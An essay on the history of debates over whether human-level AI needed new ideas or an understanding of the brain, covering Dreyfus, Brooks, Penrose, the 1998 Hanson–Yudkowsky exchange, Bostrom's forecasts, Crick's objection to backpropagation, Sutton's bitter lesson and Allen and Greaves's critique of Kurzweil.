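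Dreyfus mainly attacked programs that reason with explicit rules, so McCarthy's summary, that Dreyfus "says that AI is impossible", is too simple. Dreyfus thought neural networks at least avoided the regress, but he doubted that a network would generalise from its examples as a person would unless it shared human needs and experience. He told a story about an army project that trained a network to find tanks in photographs of a forest. The network seemed to succeed, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather. Nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, but neural networks do learn shortcuts of this kind.

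Dreyfus was right that writing down common sense would go badly. His claim that a machine must share human needs and bodily experience has held up less well. Language models generalise usefully across a very wide range of subjects, though their information about bodies comes mainly from human writing.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also thought researchers had started in the wrong place. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that intelligence should be built up from perception and movement. His main evidence was the timetable of evolution. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects but only about another 450 million to get from insects to people, who have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He inferred that moving around and surviving in a changing world is the hard part, and that reasoning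 and language are fairly simple once a creature can do that.

Brooks's robots had no central description of the world. In one, the lowest layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, a second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected the sensors to the motors, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Another robot roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks planned to keep adding layers to working robots, so he wanted one change of direction followed by much incremental progress.

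The evolutionary timetable is weaker evidence than it seems, because the time an ability took to evolve may depend on accidents, such as what there was to eat, or on whether the ability helped an animal survive before it was fully developed. In his 1991 reply to Brooks, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued that much of what people do requires concepts, which Brooks's methods did not provide. Machines later became fluent in language while household robots were still clumsy, which goes against Brooks's view of the order of development but fits rather well with his claim that perception and movement are harder than they seem.

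### Penrose and the limits of programs

Penrose's diagnosis was different in kind, because no program would satisfy it. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a program F proves statements of arithmetic and never proves a false one.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G, which amounts to "F cannot prove this statement".
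3. If F proved G, then G would be false, and F would have proved a falsehood. So F does not prove G.
4. But that is what G asserts, so G is true.
5. A mathematician who follows these steps can see that G is true, although F can never prove it.

Penrose concluded that mathematical understanding does not consist of running a program. Since he believed that computers could in principle simulate all the physics then known, he looked for a physical process they couldn't simulate. He expected to find it in a future theory joining quantum mechanics to gravity, and he thought the brain might use it in microtubules.

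McCarthy replied that Gödel and Turing had shown only that no procedure is guaranteed to solve every problem in certain areas of mathematics. People solve many problems in those areas, but they aren't guaranteed to solve all of them either. So these results don't give people an advantage over machines.

The argument also has a gap between steps 4 and 5. The mathematician knows that G is true only if she knows that F never proves a falsehood. She may know this about a simple system, but if F were a program complicated enough to describe her own reasoning, she would have no obvious way to check it. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so a program that matched them would not meet the condition in step 1. Even if Penrose were right about G, a machine that missed a few statements of this kind could still do the intellectual work that people do. His argument therefore gives little reason to think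 that human-level AI needs new physics.

Of these four, only Penrose thought a discovery about the brain was essential. Brooks took inspiration from insects but did not need to know how their neurons worked, and Dreyfus's emphasis on bodies and practice was mostly about how people live. The critics also disagreed about what was missing. McCarthy's claim that most researchers expected new ideas may well have been true, but such agreement is weaker evidence when people disagree about what problem the ideas should solve.

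### A few big ideas or many small ones?

In September 1998 two writers argued about whether AI advances through a few big ideas or many small ones. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) had invited 34 people to comment on the "singularity", the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's idea that machines more intelligent than people would transform the world too quickly for anyone to foresee the result. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list, an email forum about how technology might change human life.

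One of the thirteen, Alexander Chislenko, doubted that better hardware would be enough. If researchers could already model a small insect's intelligence, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed would give them only a lot of very fast insects. Anything more intelligent would need better design methods, which people would have to invent or machines would have to evolve automatically. This is a good objection to running a fixed program on faster computers, but it is less effective against Moravec, who expected bigger machines to run bigger programs that set themselves up by learning.

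Hanson had argued on the list that people try the easy, large improvements first, so growth comes mainly from many small ones, and that experience with AI programs supported this. Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998). He was a self-taught teenager designing a "seed AI", a program meant to improve itself until it surpassed people. He saw the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures", and summed it up as "Breakthroughs and bottlenecks". He accepted that some fields improved slowly, such as voice recognition, where he thought researchers had the right principles but lacked computing power.

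Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was very far from true, and inferred that AI depends on many little insights that take years of reading and experience to collect. He added that Yudkowsky counted Lenat's program Eurisko as a big win but ignored Lenat's lesson from it, which was to start collecting small pieces of knowledge.

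Yudkowsky took up the challenge and summarised his five big wins in a sentence each:

- Hearsay II, a speech program, replaced a hierarchy of procedures with many small ones that all read and changed the same shared data.
- Marr's theory of vision extracted simple features from an image and then built more complex features out of those.
- Neural networks caught a pattern in many small trainable parts, so that nobody had to program it explicitly.
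- Copycat, a program that solved analogies, put them together from smaller links and groupings.
- Eurisko applied general rules of thumb to the rules of thumb themselves, in order to improve them.

He said that understanding such sentences can still take years. General relativity, for instance, holds that gravity is not a force but a curvature of space-time, and that an object in free fall follows a straight line through it, but reading this summary is not enough to understand the physics. He called general relativity one complex big insight, though he admitted that it belongs to a body of science made up of small, medium and large ones. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was simply wrong. Lenat had succeeded with a big insight in Eurisko and failed with many smaller ones in Cyc. The comparison is selective, since Eurisko eventually stagnated too.

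### Does long training show that insights are small?

Hanson's argument is attractive because it needs only one undisputed fact, that good AI programmers take a long time to train. But this fact has at least three possible explanations. Programmers may have to learn many small insights, as Hanson thought, or a few ideas that are hard to absorb, as Yudkowsky thought. Or much of what they learn may be skill that nobody can write down.

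The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this last kind of knowledge tacit. He pointed out that a cyclist stays upright by steering into each fall, turning more sharply the slower the bicycle is moving. This rule is short and correct, but reading it doesn't teach people to ride. Programmers seem to have similar skills, such as sensing that a result is too good to be true or guessing where a fault lies. One would expect such a field to require a long apprenticeship whether its ideas are large or small.

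Hanson could reply that tacit skill is a mass of small insights that people have learned without noticing. That returns to the dispute between Lenat, who expected people to write such skill down eventually, and Dreyfus, who thought they couldn't. The one-page test can't settle it, because we should expect the page to disappoint whichever of them is right.

The test has a bigger problem as a way to decide whether AI needs a breakthrough. It shows at most that a few big ideas are not sufficient to make someone good at AI. The question is whether a breakthrough is necessary, and an idea can be necessary without being sufficient. Surgeons have to learn much more than the fact that germs cause infection, but surgery would be far more dangerous if nobody had discovered it. To measure how much an idea contributed, it is better to compare what people could do before and after they had it than to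 look at how long beginners take to train.

Still, the test somewhat weakens Yudkowsky's account. If a few insights were responsible for nearly all the progress, the rest of a programmer's training would have to be either very hard to absorb or tacit, but some of it probably consisted of small, useful discoveries. His list also shows how hard it was to recognise a big win at the time. Of the five, only neural networks became the basis of most AI, and he gave them no more prominence than Copycat.

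### Where the two men still differed

Yudkowsky also cited H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary biologist who had calculated that when a species adapts, a few mutations have large effects and many more have small ones. Hanson read the paper and pointed out that it assumes the environment changes suddenly and then stays the same. A species in that position makes large changes at first and smaller ones as it becomes better adapted. So the paper is not evidence that evolution proceeds by sudden bursts.

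Hanson then applied the model to AI. He thought that researchers had found the big ideas early and had found them less and less often since. He thought the hardware was the main thing that kept changing, and that some big wins had to wait until computers were powerful enough to test them. But he didn't think any of these wins was large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Neural networks fit his point about waiting for hardware very well, though he greatly underestimated how much such a win could be worth.

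Yudkowsky largely accepted this as a description of AI's past and present, but denied that researchers already had the big wins needed to reach human level. By this stage he and Hanson disagreed mostly about the future, and the history they had been arguing over could not settle that. Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky expected great discoveries because he believed he had made some, and told him this was typical of young people entering the field. Yudkowsky admitted that it was, but replied that such young people are occasionally right.

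Yudkowsky had a second reason for expecting sudden progress, which did not depend on big ideas. He imagined a program that improves its own code, then uses the extra ability to improve its code again. He expected the gains to add up to some finite total, and called a large total a breakthrough and a small one a bottleneck. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first improvement. If each is 95% as large, the total is 20 times the first.

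This changes the meaning of "breakthrough". A program could improve enormously through a long series of ordinary steps, without any human or machine having a fundamental new idea. John Clark, another member of the list, had made a similar point starting from Hanson's view. He asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovering them rose astronomically. Incremental progress would then be extremely fast. Hanson conceded that a machine able to pass on its improvements directly would change faster if everything else were equal. He wanted to know how much faster, and whether everything else was equal.

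## How much did 1990s writers think had to be learned from the brain?

People who thought AI lacked ideas could look for them in the human brain, which already does what they wanted a machine to do. Finkbeiner (1988) described a divide between researchers who thought logical rules describe the mind best and those who thought any description has to start from the mechanics of the brain.

Writers who looked to the brain disagreed about how much of it researchers had to understand. Bostrom gave one of the clearest answers of the 1990s. He listed what researchers needed to find out, argued that the list was short, and guessed how long the work would take.

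### Bostrom's three requirements

In his 1998 paper, Bostrom set Cyc aside because people had to enter every fact. He thought it might be useful for some practical tasks but would not persuade a sceptic that machines could soon surpass people. He preferred a machine that learned as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. It would need fast hardware, rules for learning, a suitable network to start with, and plenty of sensory input.

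He thought sensory input would be easy to provide because cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed. Robot limbs and a speaker would let the machine act as well as observe.

He doubted that backpropagation would be adequate for learning and was more interested in a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949. Under Hebb's rule, a connection gets stronger when the cells at both ends are active together. In the earlier network with one connection, the input was 2, the output was 1 and the target was 3. A simple version of Hebb's rule multiplies the activity at the two ends by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the weight by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. It would make the same change if the target were −3, because the rule does not use the target. A cell can therefore follow the rule without being given a target, but the rule alone gives the network no way to correct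 a mistake.

Bostrom knew that Hebb's rule was not enough. Nobody had explained, for example, how it could store structured information in long-term memory. He thought the brain also needed at least one rule that responded to rewards, and perhaps others that nobody had discovered. Even so, he guessed that the brain used very few rules, maybe two or three, and that researchers were close to knowing them.

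He gave little evidence for this, and others were less encouraging. According to *Biased Random-Walk Learning*, a 1993 paper, experiments had confirmed only Hebb's rule, which was very limited. Engineers had much more powerful methods, but these were implausible as accounts of the brain.

Bostrom was more worried about the starting network. A newborn's brain already has some structure, which genes help to create, and neuroscientists did not know exactly what that structure was. If every mental ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, researchers might have to work out thousands of them. Bostrom therefore needed to show that the inborn structure was fairly simple.

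### The evidence that the cortex is flexible

His best evidence came from experiments in which one part of the cortex did the work of another. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported that they had operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then responded to visual features. In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats' brains, and the pieces developed the arrangement of cells normally found there.

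Bostrom also cited a 1997 study of people who had been blind from an early age. When Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex of blind people reading Braille, the readers made more mistakes. The visual cortex must have been helping them to read by touch.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Children often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over, and the cortex has similar layers and cell types in different regions and even in different species. Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski argued in 1997 that the developing cortex contains few circuits designed for particular subjects, and that experience produces most of the specialised circuits in adults. Bostrom concluded that neuroscientists might need to discover only a limited amount about the brain's starting structure.

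This evidence is good, but it supports a narrower conclusion than Bostrom drew. The experiments suggest that many areas of cortex share a design, so researchers may have one design to discover instead of fifty. They don't show how complicated that design is, just as chips can be interchangeable and still be very hard to copy. Bostrom also accepted that some older parts of the brain are not interchangeable. For example, people who lose the hippocampus can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over.

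The size of the genome gives Bostrom some further support, although he did not use it. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of letters, each of which can hold 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits. His figures imply that the brain has 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, or roughly 80,000 for every bit, so the genome cannot specify them one by one. But 6 billion bits is about 750 megabytes, which leaves plenty of room for instructions to grow many different circuits.

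Bostrom himself raised the objection that some whales and dolphins have a larger cortex than people do but, he believed, lack abstract language. He suggested that the difference might be simple. People might have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, or a few changes in the cortex might have made abstract thought possible. He argued that human intelligence evolved too quickly for evolution to have added much detailed information. This is plausible, but a simple difference can be hard to find. If he was right about whales and dolphins, a researcher could copy nearly everything about the cortex and still miss what makes abstract language possible.

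### A wild guess of fifteen years

Bostrom thought researchers might know enough about the brain by 2012, though he called this "a wild guess". He meant that they would know its basic principles well enough to use them in a computer, not that they would understand every important phenomenon in the brain.

He defended the date by pointing out that computational neuroscience, the study of what brains compute and how, had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, in 1982, and had grown quickly since. Better tools were also on the way, including electrodes that could record from many cells at once, more precise drugs, improved scanners and connections between neurons and chips. These were reasons to expect more discoveries, but they didn't show how many were needed. A field that starts from almost nothing can grow a great deal in fifteen years and still be far from its goal.

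Two years later, Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, made a similar argument with a longer horizon. He said people should take seriously the possibility that everything needed for intelligent machines would be available within fifty years. Engineers had already built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. Neuroscientists had reasonably good models of the first stage of vision in the cortex, though he admitted they were still far from understanding higher-level thinking. He thought they might not have to understand it, because a system that could learn as well as a toddler could acquire adult abilities through education.

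### Crick's objection to backpropagation

Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA who had moved into neuroscience, argued in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the brain probably did not use backpropagation. If the brain already used it, neuroscientists would have had little to teach AI about learning. Crick was not hostile to the people he criticised, and had contributed a chapter to *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the 1986 book that made neural networks popular again. He thought their networks offered a fresh way to study the brain but were unrealistic in important respects.

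His complaint about learning is easiest to see in a network with two connections in a row. Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit passes on 1. The second weight is 3, so the output is 3. If the target is 5, the slope of the error with respect to the first weight is

(output − target) × second weight × input = (3 − 5) × 3 × 2 = −12.

So the first weight should go up. But if the second weight were −3, the output would be −3 and the slope would be (−3 − 5) × (−3) × 2 = 48, so the first weight should go down. Changing the first connection correctly therefore requires information about the strength of the second.

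A computer can look this up, but a brain cell has no obvious way to do so. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn* (2021) explains that a neuron receives signals from other neurons but has no access to the strengths of their connections. The error also has to travel backwards through the network, whereas a neuron normally sends signals in one direction along its axon, the fibre that carries its output. A second set of connections could carry errors back, but in the standard method these would need the same strengths as the forward ones. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always.

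In July 1997 Mu-ming Poo's team at the University of California, San Diego, reported that when it weakened the connections leading out of a neuron, the weakening spread back to the connections leading into it. In a press release carried by Newswise (1997), Poo said his team had shown that at least part of the backpropagation algorithm was biologically plausible. The finding did show signals travelling backwards, but backpropagation also has to send each connection a correction that fits its own share of the error, and a general weakening does not obviously do this.

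Others later found ways around the problem of knowing distant weights. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights. To most people's surprise the network still learned, though the method worked less well in large networks. Researchers still treat the idea that brains do something similar as a hypothesis, for example in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*.

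Crick's objection matters to AI only if a machine has to learn as the brain does. *Brains and backprop*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation could settle whether AI is missing some "secret sauce". Only a positive answer could settle this, because it would show that backpropagation is powerful enough to produce human intelligence, given the right network and experience. If the brain uses something else, backpropagation might still be powerful enough.

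Crick's criticism discouraged people from comparing backpropagation with the brain. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Beren Millidge wrote that such objections reduced interest in the connection until neural networks succeeded in the 2010s. Engineers kept using the method anyway. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and his colleagues thought neural network researchers should be very glad of that, because it would have been a serious mistake to abandon backpropagation on the grounds that neurons probably don't use it.

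### Those who wanted more from the brain

Crick regretted that most neural networks were so unlike the brain, but he also thought the brain was very hard to understand. In an interview recorded in 1993 for Web of Stories, he compared it to a modern car, which has a fairly simple engine principle but many added gadgets. People know what the gadgets do because they designed them, whereas neuroscientists have to take apart a brain that nobody designed and whose principles they don't know.

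This comparison makes Bostrom's project look harder. He needed only the brain's basic principles, but somebody studying an unfamiliar engine can't tell at first which parts are basic and which are gadgets. Crick still expected more brain-like computing to become increasingly useful, though he told Web of Stories that nobody could be sure in advance.

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, and Sejnowski argued for studying the brain closely in *The Computational Brain* (1992). They thought evolution had probably found solutions that people would never invent on their own. They also wanted researchers to study every level of the brain together, from single connections to whole systems, and to use discoveries at one level to correct theories at another. Marr had thought the levels constrained each other only loosely, so Churchland and Sejnowski were asking AI researchers to pay much more attention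 to the details of nervous tissue.

Two years earlier, Patricia Churchland and her husband, Paul, had argued in *Could a Machine Think?* that rule-based AI was unlikely to produce conscious machines but that systems that mimicked the brain might. Neither work establishes that AI has to imitate the brain. If there are a vast number of possible procedures, researchers are unlikely to guess the exact ones the brain uses, but they only need to find something that works, and there may be many procedures that do.

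Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read printed text, was more confident than any of them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected improving scanners to let researchers reverse-engineer the brain, or work out its design by examining it. He thought they could use the scans either to copy a particular person's brain in detail or to learn how each region processed information and use its methods in artificial networks. The second plan resembled Bostrom's, but Kurzweil thought the brain had many specialised regions with different designs, so he expected to borrow more from it.

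Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 researchers would be starting to understand these regions' methods and using them to design neural networks. Neural networks had become very successful by then, but not because engineers had copied their designs from brain scans. He was much more accurate about the importance of neural networks than about how people would improve them.

### Those who expected less

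The science journalist John Horgan thought neuroscientists had explained very little. The subtitle of his book *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999) says that the brain defies "Replication, Medication, and Explanation". He compared neuroscience to the nursery rhyme in which nobody can put Humpty Dumpty together again. New discoveries often gave neuroscientists more pieces without showing how to join them. For instance, they had found that separate areas of the brain respond to colour, shape and movement, but they couldn't explain how a person combines these and sees one red ball rolling across the floor.

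Horgan was right that neuroscience would not soon produce a theory of the mind. Horgan (2024) wrote in *Francis Crick's Depressing Hypothesis* that research on consciousness was still "in disarray". But some of his evidence has little to do with AI. Somebody could discover a learning rule that is useful in a machine while psychiatrists still lack good treatments for depression and philosophers still disagree about consciousness. Bostrom had asked for much less than an explanation of the mind, so Horgan's complaints do not directly refute him.

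Hugo de Garis hoped to build an artificial brain without explaining most of how it worked. At ATR, a research laboratory near Kyoto, he planned to build one with a billion neurons by 2001. His method started with random instructions for growing small networks. A computer would test each network on a task, keep the best ones, combine and alter their instructions, and test again. De Garis argued that this could produce networks too complicated for anybody to understand, because the engineer needs only a score for each one.

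De Garis later reduced the target to about 75 million neurons, divided among some 64,000 evolved modules that were supposed to control a robot kitten, but the kitten never got a working brain. He didn't have to understand how each module worked inside, but somebody still had to choose a task for each one, decide how to score it, and connect the modules so that they did something useful together. That may require as much insight as designing a brain. Bostrom cited de Garis only on fault-tolerant hardware.

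McCarthy was the least interested in neuroscience. He described the biological route and his own as a race in which "both racers seem to be walking". In the same essay, he wrote that an AI's mechanisms could very likely be organised differently from people's in useful ways. He noted that researchers had been proposing "child machines", which would learn from reading and experience, since the 1940s. He expected this to work eventually, but thought existing learning programs could represent too little about the world. Bostrom thought the missing piece was the brain's learning rule, whereas McCarthy thought even a good rule would fail in a program that could not represent what it needed to learn.

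The race left out a third possibility. Large language models use neither McCarthy's logic nor, probably, the brain's own way of learning.

### How Bostrom's predictions turned out

Bostrom's remark that backpropagation "doesn't scale well" was reasonable in 1998. *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022) describes how networks with many layers could need millions of rounds of training, which limited what researchers could do with them. This was partly because units in those networks commonly passed their total input through an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than ¼, and backpropagation multiplies the correction by that slope at every layer. With weights of about 1, a correction that passes back through ten layers shrinks to at most (¼)¹⁰, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn.

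Researchers later overcame this limit by using units with steeper slopes, choosing better starting weights, and training on much more data with faster computers. In 2012, the year Bostrom had picked for neuroscience, a network with about 650,000 neurons, trained with backpropagation, won a major image-recognition contest. Language models have since grown to hundreds of billions of weights. Bostrom was right that larger networks need far more computation, but he greatly underestimated how large a network backpropagation could train.

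Bostrom's other practical complaint was that backpropagation needs a correct answer for every output, which he thought people could supply only for specialised tasks. The method does need these answers, but they can come from the data. If a network has to predict the word that follows "the cat sat on the", the text contains the answer, so nobody has to label anything. *Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, 2020) lists language modelling and other kinds of next-step prediction among the method's successes. Bostrom had not considered that ordinary text could provide almost unlimited practice in a fairly general task.

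These two mistakes weaken Bostrom's case for learning from the brain. He wanted neuroscience to supply the learning rule largely because the existing one, backpropagation, seemed inadequate. Once engineers could use backpropagation to train large networks on ordinary text, they needed the brain's own rule less. They could still need it for something that language models do badly, but his original reasons no longer show that they do.

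The 2012 date was also wrong. In 2021, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that he thought accounts of how the brain might learn were "still missing something". Bostrom's view of the cortex has fared better. Millidge reports that more neuroscientists now see it as a general-purpose learner, though this is a trend in opinion and not proof. Bostrom may have been roughly right that the cortex begins with a flexible design, but much too optimistic about how soon anyone would work out its details.

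He checked his forecast several times. In August 2000 he thought hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, and noted that software was harder to measure. In October 2005 he saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, but said that neuroscience was advancing rapidly. He reported that the Blue Brain project planned to build an accurate software copy of a small, 10,000-neuron column of cortex in two or three years. By then he was following projects that copied neurons in great detail, although he had argued in 1998 that researchers could leave most of the detail out.

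In March 2008 he wrote that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033, the end of the period named in his original abstract, at less than 50%. He explained that he had set out "the case for" expecting it and had never denied there was a case against. The original paper gave no probability for that date, so it's hard to know whether he had become more doubtful or had held this view from the start.

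## If nobody understands the brain, can anyone build its equal?

Neuroscientists still don't agree on how the brain learns, and some writers have concluded that human-level AI must wait until they do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence.
2. Nobody understands how the brain produces it.
3. People cannot build the equal of something until they understand how that thing works.
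4. Therefore nobody can build a human-level machine until somebody understands the brain.

Few critics dispute the first two premises. The disagreement is about premise 3, which is less obvious than it looks. An engineer might understand intelligence in general without knowing much about brains, or she might understand neither and know only a procedure that tends to produce intelligent machines.

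### Aircraft and birds

The usual reply is that aircraft aren't copies of birds. Hayes and Ford made this argument more fully than most in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), and returned to it in *On Computational Wings* (Scientific American, 1998). Early inventors built flapping wings and put beaks on their machines. Hayes and Ford thought this made sense when people knew almost nothing about flight, because copying as much of a bird as possible could at least show which parts mattered. But they thought progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on separate problems. The Wright brothers worked on lift, balance, steering and the ratio of power to weight one at a time, using unbirdlike devices such as box kites and launching catapults.

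This history is a little oversimplified. The German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal studied the curved wings of storks and published his measurements in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* in 1889. The Wrights started from his figures. In a letter of May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers balanced their own gliders by twisting the wings with wires. Decades later, Orville said he couldn't think of anything they had first learned from birds. Perhaps the buzzards only confirmed an idea the brothers already had. Either way, the brothers balanced their gliders without knowing how a buzzard's nerves and muscles produced the twist.

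The Wrights did understand something about flight, however. Felin and Holweg (2024) use heavier-than-air flight as an example of how a theory about causes leads people to run experiments that produce new data. When the Wrights' 1901 glider gave much less lift than they expected from the published figures, they built a wind tunnel and tested about two hundred small wings. Their success refutes premise 3 as it stands, because they did not understand the natural example, but it doesn't show that they could have succeeded without understanding flight.

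### Steam engines, evolution and training

Engineers built steam engines before anyone had a theory of how heat becomes work. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water, which condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, so atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Newcomen could draw on what earlier experimenters had learned about vacuums, but Sadi Carnot didn't begin a theory of heat and work until 1824, and he did so largely by thinking about engines that already existed.

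Before Carnot's theory, engineers could see that their engines worked but couldn't tell how much better they could get. In its modern form, the theory limits the share of heat that an engine can turn into work to 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a cold side at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Newcomen's engines achieved roughly 1% or less.

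Evolution is a more extreme case, because it produced the brain itself without understanding anything. But it had hundreds of millions of years, so it shows only that understanding is unnecessary in principle. A defender of premise 3 can still say that people, who have much less time, need to understand what they are doing.

Training a neural network is a much faster search. Engineers choose the network, the examples and how to score errors, but they don't have to know the best weights in advance. The makers of a language model understand how it was trained far better than how it works, and they can't simply read its finished weights to find out how it answers a question.

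In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that massive amounts of hardware could partly substitute for deep mathematical insight, but he preferred a route that would force programmers to understand their machine, ideally well enough to prove theorems about how it would behave.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn from rewards), thought it was usually a mistake to try to build an understanding of the mind into AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that make use of more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin".

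His examples come from several parts of AI. Most chess researchers had wanted programs that used a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. The same thing happened about twenty years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Computer vision researchers built programs around edges and simple solid shapes, and later discarded them for neural networks.

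Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power will stay the same, because a typical project is too short for it to change much. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, a researcher can afford four times as much after three years, and human knowledge built into the program may still help more than that increase. After fifteen years, she can afford about a thousand times as much. By then the knowledge may be a hindrance, because it tends to complicate the program and make the extra power harder to use.

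Rodney Brooks replied within days in a blog post called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the people who designed the neural networks Sutton admired had built a good deal of their own knowledge into them. For example, the networks used for vision apply the same small detector across the whole image, because their designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. Sutton acknowledges this design but treats it as a minor exception.

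The bitter lesson is strong evidence against premise 3, at least for the tasks Sutton discusses. It is much weaker evidence that AI can do without breakthroughs, because somebody has to invent the general methods. Sutton says that the speech researchers' efforts became a waste once computing power was available "and a means was found to put it to good use". DeLong (2025) asked in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* which problems the lesson applies to and what tools people would need for the rest. The lesson may be limited to tasks like chess, Go and speech recognition, where a computer can easily check whether it has won the game or transcribed the words correctly.

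### Kassan's sceptical case

Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in Skeptic magazine in 2006, is one of the bluntest defences of the argument from ignorance. Kassan wrote that neuroscience had no unifying theory, and so "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He thought new discoveries were making matters worse. Over thirty years, estimates of the number of neurons had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and cells that scientists had thought only provided structural support turned out to have other functions.

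Kassan then estimated how much code a simulation of the cortex would need. He assumed the cortex has a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) connections. With one line of code for each, the program would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. Large software projects fail more often than small ones, so he put the chance of finishing this one at effectively zero.

He considered the possibility that the program might be short, with all the complexity in the data, but his worst mistake was to call the distinction unimportant. People build a language model by writing a fairly short training program, and the computer sets the weights, so nobody has to write a line of code for each one. His other arithmetic isn't reliable either. He said that a network with three layers of 64 units could have up to about 17 million connections, but the arrangement he described has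 about 10,000. He seems to have multiplied four 64s together instead of adding up the connections between each pair of layers.

Kassan was right that people could not test such a network properly. Even a grid of 8 by 8 squares, each black or white, has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, or about 18 billion billion. And when a network gives a bad answer, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Today's language models still have both problems. These are good reasons not to trust a network completely, but they didn't stop people from building useful ones.

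He also compared AI unfavourably with aviation. Fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight, airlines were carrying passengers and aircraft had broken the sound barrier, whereas fifty years of AI had produced "nothing but promises and failures". But he counted aviation's fifty years from the first success and AI's from the first attempts. Counted from early attempts, aviation had also achieved little after fifty years. George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, and by 1849 his best result was a glider that reportedly lifted a boy off the ground for a few yards.

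### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They disputed Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far surpass people by about 2045. They argued that running existing programs faster would not be enough, and that the necessary new software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in alfin2200, 2011).

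This sounds like premise 3, but Allen and Greaves's full argument was more careful. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks it into steps and lists three possible sources for the software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent that people create from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take a very long time.

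Allen and Greaves based their case against the first on what they called the "complexity brake". In the main passage, which Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argued that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they go deeper into a natural system, so each further step gets harder. They thought the brain was an especially bad case because evolution and experience have shaped each of its structures and circuits individually, whereas a computer's memory consists of billions of identical transistors.

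Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports an argument that copying a brain would still require understanding it. The argument compares this to simulating a bird's flight, which would take a knowledge of how the bird's parts work together as well as a complete diagram of its anatomy. This is a fair objection to simulating a bird, but the Wright brothers weren't trying to simulate one when they built their airplane.

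The remaining route was to build something from scratch. Allen and Greaves said that AI programs were still brittle, meaning that they failed outside the narrow tasks they were designed for. They expected this route to need many more discoveries, including theories worthy of a Nobel prize, and saw no reason for such discoveries to arrive on a steady exponential curve. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near, though they did not claim that human-level AI was impossible.

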